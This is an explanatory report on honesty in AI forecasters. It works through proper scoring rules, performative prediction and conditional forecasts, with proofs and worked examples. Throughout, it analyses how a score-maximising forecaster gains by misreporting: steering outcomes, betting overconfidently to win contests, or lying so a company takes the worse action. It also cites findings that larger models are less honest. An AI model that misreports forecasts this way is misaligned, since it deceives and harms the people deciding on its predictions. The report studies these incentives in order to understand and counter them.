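# Does an AI forecaster stay honest when nobody acts on its predictions?

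## What honesty means for a forecaster, and three ways its forecasts are used

An AI forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for events whose outcomes it does not yet know. The theory of how to reward forecasters, human or machine, for reporting what they believe goes back to weather forecasting in the 1950s. AI safety researchers took it up because of a proposal to make very capable AI safer by building an "oracle", a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals on its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule for scoring predictions could serve as an oracle's training objective. Whether the oracle would then report its beliefs depends partly on what people do with its answers.

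Suppose a company asks a forecaster whether a project will succeed, and the forecaster answers 70%. The company could treat that same forecast in three ways. If an assistant files it unread, the forecast is *ignored* and changes nothing. If a manager reads it, worries that 70% is too low and adds two engineers to the project, the forecast is *advisory*, because it influences what people do without settling it. If the company has a standing rule to fund any project with a forecast of 60% or more, the forecast is *decisive*, because it alone determines what the company does.

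### Honest, accurate, calibrated

A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. A forecaster that believes a project has a 70% chance of success but reports 90% to please the sponsor is dishonest, even if the project succeeds. A forecast can be honest even if the belief behind it is a poor one. If the project team exaggerated its progress, a forecaster that trusted the team's reports might honestly say 70% when a better-informed observer would say 40%. A single failed project also doesn't show that 70% was wrong, since three in ten projects with a 70% chance of success should fail.

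*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between honesty and accuracy with a football referee who must rely on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they err and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but wrong, and nobody in that position could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, and so overrules a correct call. This referee is also honest but wrong, but the error comes from a false belief about the linesmen, since all the information needed was available. The paper defines honesty for flat assertions as stating whatever one thinks most likely, so someone who believes a project has a 70% chance of success can honestly say "the project will succeed". A forecaster that reports probabilities faces a stricter standard. If it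 holds the same belief, it must report 70%, and 100% would be a misreport.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if, across many forecasts, events happen as often as it predicts, so that about 70% of the projects it rates at 70% succeed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts made at the US Weather Bureau. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They may well have believed the probabilities they gave, which would make them honest but poorly calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being honest. If it knows which projects are in trouble but reports the company's average success rate for all of them, it will look perfectly calibrated while withholding most of what it believes.

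Researchers use "honest" in different ways. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use it for a predictor that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, though it can still be mistaken. This definition combines whether forecasts match the forecaster's judgment with how well they match the observations, two properties that the Weather Bureau's figures suggest keeping apart. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called the first property consistency and the second quality, and distinguished both from a forecast's value to the people who make decisions with it. In this report, "honesty" means consistency in Murphy's sense.

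All of this assumes that the forecaster has a belief to compare with its report. That is a mild assumption about a person, but it creates a practical problem with an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models a factual question three times in neutral terms, along with two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and counted a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then compared that belief with what the model said when it had a reason to lie. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

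The method assumes that a model says what it believes when nothing depends on its answer. It therefore cannot test whether a forecaster is honest when nobody uses its forecast.

A system could also satisfy the definition by changing its belief to match the report it wants to give. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) attributes this risk to an overly simple definition of honesty, and still counts honesty as a desirable trait. A forecaster whose events resolve is partly protected from this risk, because its score depends only on the report and the outcome. If it convinces itself that an event is 90% likely, it receives the same penalty as a forecaster that reports 90% without believing it.

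### How a score can reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a reward or penalty. Brier, who proposed the best-known one, worried about forecasters "playing the system". Brier observed that under many scoring schemes, forecasters can work out how different forecasts would affect their score more easily than they can work out the weather, so they report something other than what they expect.

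Brier's remedy was to penalise the square of the error. Write *p* for the reported probability that the project succeeds. If it succeeds, the penalty is (1 − *p*)²; if it fails, the penalty is *p*². A forecaster that believes 0.7 expects to pay

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of report can lower it. The second term is the added penalty for reporting something other than the belief, and it is zero only at *p* = 0.7. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty (*p* = 1) raises it to 0.30.

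Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, which equals 0.7 − 0.4*p* and keeps falling as *p* rises. The forecaster would then do best by reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the probability it believes, provided that the report cannot change the outcome. The squared penalty and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the negative of this score is the loss that developers use to train large language models. The basic training of these models therefore already uses a strictly proper rule, and the models'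 predictions cannot change the outcome because the text they predict has already been written.

Squared error also rewards knowledge, which calibration alone does not. Brier worked through ten forecasts for occasions on three of which it rained. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been exactly calibrated over the ten, and would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are double those of the formula above, and 0.42 is the 0.21 of the project example over again.)

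The computer scientist John McCarthy framed the problem in terms of payment in a 1956 paper on the value of information. In a letter looking back on the paper, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payments are meant first to get the weatherman to state his actual subjective probabilities, and then to get him to run experiments, at his own expense, whenever the client would have thought them worth running.

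A squared penalty partly serves the second aim. Suppose that a day's investigation would move the project forecaster's belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. The expected penalty would then be either 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.21 without the investigation. Whether that reduction justifies a day's work depends on how much money the client attaches to each point. Without the score, the forecaster loses a reason to investigate and a reason to be candid.

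McCarthy also stated the assumption that the whole construction depends on. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote it from the 1956 paper: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast. This is true of rain but often not of a project's success. If a report of 70% gets the project two more engineers and a report of 90% gets it none, the chance of success depends on the report, and the calculation above no longer holds because it kept the 0.7 fixed while *p* varied. Researchers call a forecast that changes the probability of its own event performative.

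### What "nobody acts" can mean

"Nobody acts on the forecast" can describe several situations that are easy to confuse. In the simplest, the forecast is saved in a file that nobody reads, so it has no effect on the project.

Somebody may also read the forecast and not follow it. The manager may think the 70% too gloomy and leave the plan alone, but repeat the figure at a meeting. The team may then work harder or start looking for other jobs. Such a forecast counts as ignored only if the project's chances are the same as they would have been if the forecast had given any other number, which is harder to establish than whether the manager acted on it.

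Or people may mean that nobody scores the forecast by comparing it with the outcome once the outcome is known. This is independent of whether anyone used the forecast. A script can score thousands of forecasts that no one has read, and a forecast that led someone to release a large budget may never be scored.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), an essay on weather forecasting, opens with Murphy's remark that forecasts have no intrinsic value and gain value by influencing their users' decisions. By that standard, an ignored forecast is worthless to its owner, but it can still be honest and be scored.

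Crossing the two distinctions gives six situations for the project forecast.

| | Ignored | Advisory | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored** | The forecast stays in a file until the project ends; a script then computes the penalty. | The manager adjusts staffing after reading it; the forecaster later pays a penalty based on the result. | The funding rule applies the number; the forecaster pays a penalty if the project runs and yields a result. |
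| **Unscored** | The forecast stays in a file for good. | The manager adjusts staffing; nobody checks the number afterwards. | The funding rule applies the number; nobody checks it afterwards. |

The table leaves out what the forecaster knows about how its forecast will be used. Incentives depend on what the forecaster expects, so one that wrongly thinks the board will read its number has the same reason to shade it as one whose number the board does read. A forecaster that mistakes a real funding decision for an exercise has no such reason. Whether anyone scores a forecast, whether anyone acts on it and whether the forecaster can tell are separate facts, but an experiment that changes one may change another by accident.

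### Choosing for a score and being shaped by one

The forecaster in the arithmetic above compares the expected penalties for reporting 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and chooses the report with the lowest. This reasonably describes McCarthy's weatherman, who wants the money, but it may or may not describe an AI model. Developers score a model's answers during training and use the scores to adjust it, but after release its answers usually bring it neither reward nor penalty. According to Friedl and colleagues, a scoring rule takes the forecaster's aims as given and rewards honesty in a particular situation, whereas training is supposed to produce a system that answers honestly when people simply ask, even though it has nothing to gain or lose.

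Some models may retain the first pattern. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader, the process that evaluates its answers, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking forecaster would report 70% because it expects a squared penalty. If it became convinced that there would be no penalty, it would no longer have that reason, and its report would depend on its other goals.

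The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the opposing view, in which reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" without becoming what the agent wants. On this view, past scores have strengthened whatever internal steps led to good forecasts, and the model follows those steps when it is asked a question. It doesn't calculate penalties, so the absence of a penalty gives it no reason to change. Its habits could still be narrower than its developers hope, and fail on kinds of questions that training never covered. Similarly, McCarthy remarked in the letter that one would not expect a contractor to do sloppy work on the last job before retirement merely because a reputation was no longer useful.

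A good training record does not show which kind of forecaster one has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that quite different motivations, from a desire for reward to a bundle of learned habits, can all produce behaviour that training favours. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned either to judge the code or to predict the engineer, and its labels would differ only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. Forecasts have an advantage here because they can be graded against the event itself. But a forecaster that reports its belief and one that reports whatever will score best still give identical answers as long as the scoring rule is strictly proper and the report cannot affect the event.

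Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system that predicts the effects of its published answers from one that chooses its answers for their effects. The first kind of system could know that publishing a forecast of 70% will cause the manager to add engineers, take that into account when estimating the project's chances, and still have no preference about whether the engineers come.

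## Proofs about forecasts that are ignored or taken as advice

The proofs in this section assume a forecaster that always gives the report with the best expected score. They show which reports have the best expected score under a scoring rule, and these results hold whether or not a trained model is trying to optimise its score.

### When a forecast changes nothing

If a script scores the project forecast but nobody reads it, a strictly proper rule makes the forecaster's belief its only best report. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery that explains why all such rules work in the same way. Behind each of them is a strictly convex curve *G*, shaped like a bowl, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If the forecaster reports *p*, its expected score is the height, at its belief *q*, of the tangent that touches the bowl at *p*:

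*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*)(*q* − *p*),

where *g*(*p*) is the slope of the tangent. A tangent lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster scores highest by touching the bowl at its own belief. Its expected score is then *G*(*q*). For the squared penalty, *G*(*q*) is −*q*(1 − *q*), which means that an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.25 on a coin toss but only 0.09 on an event it considers 90% likely. Some events are easier to score well on than others, and a forecaster whose reports change nothing has no way to make its events easier.

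If nobody acts on the forecast or scores it, the forecaster's expected reward is the same whether it reports 0%, 70% or 100%. Theory therefore predicts that the forecaster will be indifferent between reports, with no incentive either to be honest or to deceive.

When a forecaster is indifferent between reports, even a slight incentive can determine which one it gives. Suppose the project forecaster believes the probability is 70%, but loses 0.01(*p* − 0.9)² for reporting *p* to a sponsor who hopes to hear 90%. If it also faces a squared penalty for misreporting its belief, that much larger penalty keeps its best report at 70.2%. Without the squared penalty, its best report is 90%, and this would be true for any positive weight in place of 0.01.

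A weak incentive to be honest would work just as well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers paying a forecaster a fixed amount whatever it reports and whatever happens, while an auditor imposes a penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the true probability. The fixed pay gives the forecaster no reason to misreport, so the penalty makes the truth its only best report. Chan compares the arrangement to a salary. It requires an auditor who can recognise a misreport, which is difficult when the misreport is a plausible probability, and Chan leaves open how anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

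### When winning matters more than the score

A forecaster that wants to come first in a contest can be dishonest even when its forecasts are ignored. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coins. Before a contest begins, someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. If it is heads, every flip in the contest lands heads with probability 2/3, and if it is tails, with probability 1/3. The contestants must submit all their forecasts before seeing any flips, so the honest forecast for each flip is 1/2.

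Three forecasters enter, and the organisers use the logarithmic score. The expected scores per flip (higher is better) are as follows.

| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin shows heads | Hidden coin shows tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A strictly proper rule guarantees the honest forecaster the best average score, but it comes second in both cases. In a contest of 100 flips, it wins only if between 42 and 58 land heads, which happens about 4% of the time. The forecaster that always answers 2/3 wins nearly half the time, although its expected score is worse.

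The answers to real questions can also depend on the same unknown event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible results of the presidential election, but one trying to rank first would pick one result and answer every question as if it were certain. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning. They found it unclear whether language models make such bets, partly because the models' answers were not very consistent with one another.

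This can cause trouble even if no forecaster plans it. A developer who tests many models with different biases and keeps the top scorer will probably keep one whose overconfidence happened to match events. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that the unknown result of any one election can sway the scores in only one period.

Their paper also covers wrongly recorded outcomes. Under a proper score, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability that an event will be recorded as happening, which can differ from the probability that it happens. If the scorer records 2% of outcomes the wrong way round, the best report for an event with a 70% chance is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3, or 69.2%. The difference matters most near certainty, where the logarithmic score penalizes errors most heavily. Paleka and colleagues calculate that,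 when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster scores better by keeping its reports within certain limits than by reporting every true probability. At an error rate of 2%, the best limits are about 4% and 96%. The score therefore favors less honest reporting, though by less than a thousandth of a point on average.

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Once people react to a forecast, there may be no honest forecast to give. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought this problem was fatal for economics. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

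Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described forecasts that come true because people react to them. In his example from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), a rumour spreads in 1932 that a solvent bank is insolvent, and depositors make it insolvent by rushing to withdraw their savings. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. A footnote mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour.

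Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that starts out false, and warned that the prophet will later cite events as proof of having been right all along. A scoring rule compares the forecast with the outcome, so it would still give an excellent score to someone whose false rumour brought about the event it predicted.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern with proofs. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could take its own effect into account and still come true.

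Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument using only school calculus. Suppose *f*(*p*) is the probability that the project succeeds after the forecaster has announced *p*. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true chance can't be lower, and if it announces 100%, the true chance can't be higher. The graph of *f* therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where forecast and truth agree, and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is called a fixed point. There *f*(*p*) = *p*, so the forecast is correct after people have reacted to it.

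The proof requires people's response to change continuously with the forecast, and it does not always do so. Suppose that any forecast below 60% alarms the project team enough that they work weekends, which raises the chance of success to 75%, while any other forecast leaves it at 50%. Then no forecast is correct, because any forecast below 60% is too low and any other is too high.

Economists also questioned whether a forecaster could find the correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, proved that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies,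 unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that most self-defeating predictions leave at least one correct prediction available in principle.

Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that whether a public forecast can be correct depends on how people respond to one another. Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while others imitate what they expect, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people do the opposite, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone imitates, a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private one exists, because the announcement determines what everyone will do.

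Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated public forecasts without knowing the response function or assuming it is continuous. The forecaster adjusts its forecasts as it observes outcomes, and its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. In the weekend example, a forecaster could announce 59% about two times in five and 61% otherwise. The projects would succeed about 60% of the time, matching the average forecast, but those rated 59% would succeed 75% of the time and those rated 61% only half the time. Perdomo's guarantee covers a set of tests chosen in advance, and for a response with a jump like this one, no forecaster could pass a test that checks the two groups separately.

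Perdomo also warns that calibrated public forecasts can be nearly useless. A forecaster might announce 50% for every project and be exactly right each time, because the announcement produces a 50% chance, even though a different announcement would have made the outcomes far more predictable. The forecaster misses a chance to reduce prediction error, but the example is also worrying for anyone who wants an honest adviser, because the forecast with the lowest error can differ from the honest one.

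### More than one honest answer

If a forecaster's belief depends on its own report, a report is honest only if it matches the belief the forecaster holds after making it. These honest reports are the fixed points, and there may be several.

Oesterheld and colleagues return to the bank run. A newspaper's AI forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

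*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 30% calms readers somewhat, and the chance of a run on the bank falls to 24.6%. A forecast of 75% alarms them, and the chance rises to 77.2%. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each exactly right once readers have reacted. The newspaper could honestly publish any of these three, but its choice would matter a great deal to the bank's owners.

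Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this choice among several correct answers as the real danger. Heitzig argues that people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by its answer, but that the system could learn to use the way it chooses to influence them further. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule set in advance.

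A score can give the forecaster a reason to prefer one honest forecast over another. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected squared penalty of 0.24, against 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%, so the forecaster would avoid 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once it has been made) never scores best if it lies between other fixed points.

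The expected squared penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports a 100% chance of a run, not when it gives any of the three honest forecasts. After a report of 100%, the actual chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054. The report overstates the risk, but it is nearly right because it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money.

### The best report under a squared penalty

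A straight-line response makes it possible to calculate how large such distortions are. Suppose that an encouraging forecast helps the project, because good staff join projects that look likely to succeed. Let

*f*(*p*) = *p*\* + *a*(*p* − *p*\*).

Here *p*\* is the fixed point and *a* is the influence slope, which measures how much the true probability changes when the report changes. With *a* = 0.3, raising the report by ten percentage points raises the chance of success by three points. With *a* = 0, the forecast is ignored.

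The expected penalty is the one from the project example, except that the true probability now depends on the report:

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = *p*² + *f*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

At the best report, a small change in *p* makes no difference to the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2*p* − 2*f*(*p*) + *a*(1 − 2*p*) = 0, or

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *a*(*p* − ½).

The left side is the amount by which the report overstates the true chance. It is zero if the forecast has no influence or if the report is exactly 50%. Otherwise it grows with the influence slope and with the distance from 50%. Solving for the report gives

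*p* = *p*\* + *a*(*p*\* − ½)/(1 − 2*a*).

This holds for slopes below one half, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Chan derived a formula that reduces to the same expression when there is no audit. For a project whose fixed point is 70%, where an honest report always has an expected penalty of 0.21, the formula gives these results.

| Influence slope | Best report | True chance after that report | Expected penalty |
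|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 0.2095 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.2010 |
| 0.375 | 100% | 81.25% | 0.1875 |

At a slope of 0.1, the forecaster overstates the project's chance of success by 2.25 percentage points and gains almost nothing by it. At 0.3, it overstates the chance by 10.5 points. At 0.375, it reports 100%, even though the project would still fail almost one time in five. It also reports 100% when its influence is stronger than that.

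A forecaster with some influence distorts its reports in the direction that makes the outcome easier to predict. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is highest when the true chance is 50%, so the forecaster gains by pushing the chance away from 50%. For a project with a fixed point of 30%, the same calculation at a slope of 0.3 gives a report of 15%, which would make a struggling project even less likely to succeed.

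Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of changing a forecast into learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world to make it easier to predict. Raising the forecast from 70% to 85% would increase the expected penalty by 0.0225 if the true chance stayed at 70%. But announcing 85% raises that chance to 74.5%, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.0315, for a net reduction of 0.009.

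Even a slight influence on the outcome makes some misreporting worthwhile. The penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the benefit from steering the outcome grows only in proportion to that size, so the benefit is larger when the misreport is small enough.

A lower forecast can also raise the true chance, as in the original project example, where a gloomy forecast brought extra engineers. With a slope of −0.3, the best report is 66.25%, and the true chance after that report is 71.1%. The forecaster now understates the chance, but its report still moves the chance away from 50%.

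The slope in these formulas is the forecaster's own estimate, because its incentives depend on what it expects. If it wrongly assumes a slope of 0.3 for a forecast that nobody reads, it still reports 85%, and the error is 15 points instead of 10.5.

Other strictly proper rules give different numbers. With a fixed point of 70% and a slope of 0.3, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 79.5%, when the true chance is 72.8%. Audits also help. In Chan's model, an auditor who imposes an extra expected penalty of (*p* − *p*\*)² reduces the best report from 85% to 74.3%. Chan proved that no finite audit penalty restores exact honesty under any strictly proper rule, unless the true probability is one half or the outcome is certain.

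Chan's standard for an honest forecast is the probability before anyone hears it. This equals the fixed point in the straight-line model, but not always in other models. Chan also models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite starts with a 70% chance, announcing 70% reduces it to 66.8%, while announcing about 67.5% leaves it at 67.5%. Announcing 70% is honest by Chan's standard but not by the definition used here, which favours 67.5% because a forecaster that foresees the reaction does not believe 70% after announcing it.

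### How much a better scoring rule can fix

The squared penalty might simply be a poor choice of rule. Oesterheld and colleagues examined all the alternatives at once, using the bowl-shaped curve *G* and its slope *g*. For two outcomes, if the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

*g*′(*p*)(*p* − *f*(*p*)) = *g*(*p*)*f*′(*p*),

where *f*′(*p*) is the influence slope at that point and *g*′(*p*) is the curvature of the bowl. An honest report makes the left side zero. The right side is zero only at the very bottom of the bowl or where the influence slope is zero.

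Their Theorem 2 generalizes this. If the response function *f* is drawn at random from a smooth spread of possibilities, and the scoring rule is smooth and strictly proper, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is a best report. For such a fixed point to be a best report, the response function would have to be flat there, or the fixed point would have to fall exactly where an honest forecast's expected score is lowest. A random draw will almost never produce either. The theorem's assumptions exclude ignored forecasts, whose response function is flat everywhere, so it does not show that honesty is rare among them. It also does not give the size of the misreports.

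Theorem 3 limits their size. For two outcomes, the best report satisfies

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ |*f*′(*p*)| · |*g*(*p*)| / *g*′(*p*).

With more outcomes, the inequality has the same form, but vector lengths replace the absolute values and the smallest curvature in any direction replaces *g*′(*p*). If *L* is the largest absolute value of the influence slope, the error with two outcomes under the squared penalty is at most *L*|*p* − ½|, and so never more than *L*/2. The straight-line example reaches the first of these bounds. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22*L*. A user who knows that *L* is at most 0.1 knows that the forecast is within 5 percentage points of the truth under the squared penalty and within about 2.2 under the logarithmic score.

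The guarantee holds but is narrow, because a nearly accurate forecast can still have changed the event drastically. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response with a slope of 0.97 and a single fixed point at 80%. Announcing 0% then reduces the true chance to 2.4%. The squared penalty favours this forecast, which is 2.4 points off, over the honest forecast of 80%, which would have been exactly right.

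#### Two outcomes

The inequality suggests making *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*) small everywhere, which an exponential function does for two outcomes. If *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), the ratio is 1/*K* at every probability, and the error is at most *L*/*K*. This proves Theorem 5, that for any limit *L* on the influence slope and any tolerance, some strictly proper rule keeps every best report within that tolerance of the truth. (The constant *K* printed in the paper's proof is half of what its inequality requires, but the theorem still holds.) With a slope of 0.3 and a tolerance of one percentage point, *K* must be 30. In the project example, the best report then drops from 85% to 71.4%, at which the true chance is 70.4%.

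The drawback of this rule is that it penalizes a given misreport about 160,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 70% as when it is 30%. If the misreport costs a human expert one cent at the lower probability, it costs about $1,600 at the higher one. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained on such a rule could be much worse at predicting probabilities where the penalties are small than where they are large.

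The rule also gives the forecaster a strong incentive to make the event more likely. The expected score of an honest report rises steeply with *p*, so the forecaster scores best by choosing the highest fixed point available. In the bank example, it would announce a roughly 90% chance of a run, which would make a run likely. Writing the rule in terms of "no run" would reverse the incentive and produce a forecast near 10%. The rule's designer therefore has to know which outcome is better, which puts a preference back into a system that was only supposed to predict.

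Theorem 6 shows that uneven stakes are not just a defect of the exponential formula. Take any proper rule that keeps errors below ε whenever the influence slope is at most *L*. Set ε/(*L* + 1) as a unit, and compare the cost of overstating the true probability by four units at different points between *l* and *h*, both some distance from 0 and 1. The largest cost is at least

*L*/(2*L* + 6) × [3(*L* + 1)/(*L* + 3)]^((*L* + 1)(*h* − *l*)/(8ε) − 5/2)

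times the smallest. The exponent contains 1/ε, so the ratio explodes as the tolerance shrinks. At moderate tolerances the bound is weak. For a slope of 0.3, a tolerance of one percentage point and probabilities between 25% and 75%, it comes to 0.12, which excludes nothing, since the ratio of the largest to the smallest is always at least 1. At a tolerance of a tenth of a point it exceeds 23,000. The theorem thus rules out a practical rule for very precise honesty, and leaves open whether some milder rule than the exponential could achieve rough honesty.

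#### Three outcomes

Theorem 7 shows that even an impractical rule no longer helps if the project can finish on time, finish late or be cancelled. For any positive limit on the forecast's influence, some tolerance is so small that no proper scoring rule can guarantee a best report within it.

The proof uses the bowl's contour lines. With three outcomes, the bowl sits over a triangle of possible forecasts, and an honest forecaster's expected score is the same everywhere along a contour. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response in which moving the report along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, where scores are better. A designer could deter this misreport only by making the contour bend sharply, which lowers the score for misreporting along it. A contour of a convex bowl can't bend sharply along its whole length, so misreporting always raises the expected score somewhere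 on it. With two outcomes, the report and the true probability move along the same line, with no sideways direction, and enough curvature can keep them close.

The proof shows that a small error is unavoidable. When influence is weak, this error is about 0.013*L*, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. At a slope of *L* = 0.1 that is 0.0013, which few users would notice. The squared penalty guarantees only that the error stays below 0.082. The best possible rule for three outcomes could have an error anywhere between those two figures.

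All these results assume that the forecaster can take its own influence into account when it chooses a report. The incentive to steer the outcome disappears if a procedure instead holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the report, then repeats the process with the new probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several such learning procedures lead to fixed points or close to them. The fixed point the forecaster reaches depends on where it started, not on which one would score best.

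## Proofs about forecasts that select the action

A company that lets forecasts determine which of two ways it runs a project needs the chance of success under each. The forecaster gives these as conditional forecasts, which state how likely an outcome would be if the company took a given action. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, put such forecasts in a table with one row per action. In their example, an energy company receives a forecast that solar power would make a profit with probability 2/3 and wind power with probability 2/5. If its decision rule is to take the action with the best chance of profit, it invests in solar.

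Conditional forecasts solve one problem from the previous section, where people's reactions could make every possible forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents that outcome, which otherwise always happens, so any single probability the forecaster gives is wrong. The forecaster can still correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements stay true however officials react, because each specifies whether distancing is imposed.

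Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which the first condition fails. A professor asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant, picks one, and then orders. A pessimistic forecast for a restaurant may lead the professor to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. The second condition fails if a manager adds engineers mainly to projects the manager privately knows are in trouble. Projects with extra engineers will then do badly, even if the engineers help.

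Even when both conditions hold, the company takes only one action. If it invests in solar, it learns whether solar made a profit but not whether wind would have, so it can score only the solar row of the table.

### A lie that never meets an outcome

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a forecaster can exploit the fact that the forecast for the action not taken is never scored. In their example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The company takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, using the logarithmic rule.

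If the forecaster is honest, the company takes action 1, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

Suppose the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and stays honest about action 2. The company now takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie raises the forecaster's score and halves the company's chance of success. It also scores better under the squared penalty, with an expected penalty of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for honesty.

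The forecaster gains because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. It picks the easier event here, instead of shifting a probability to make its event easier as it did in the previous section. Under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats success and failure alike, the forecaster expects a higher score from steering the company to the worse of two actions whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%. If the chances were 90% and 70%, the better action would also be the more predictable one, and the forecaster would do best by being honest.

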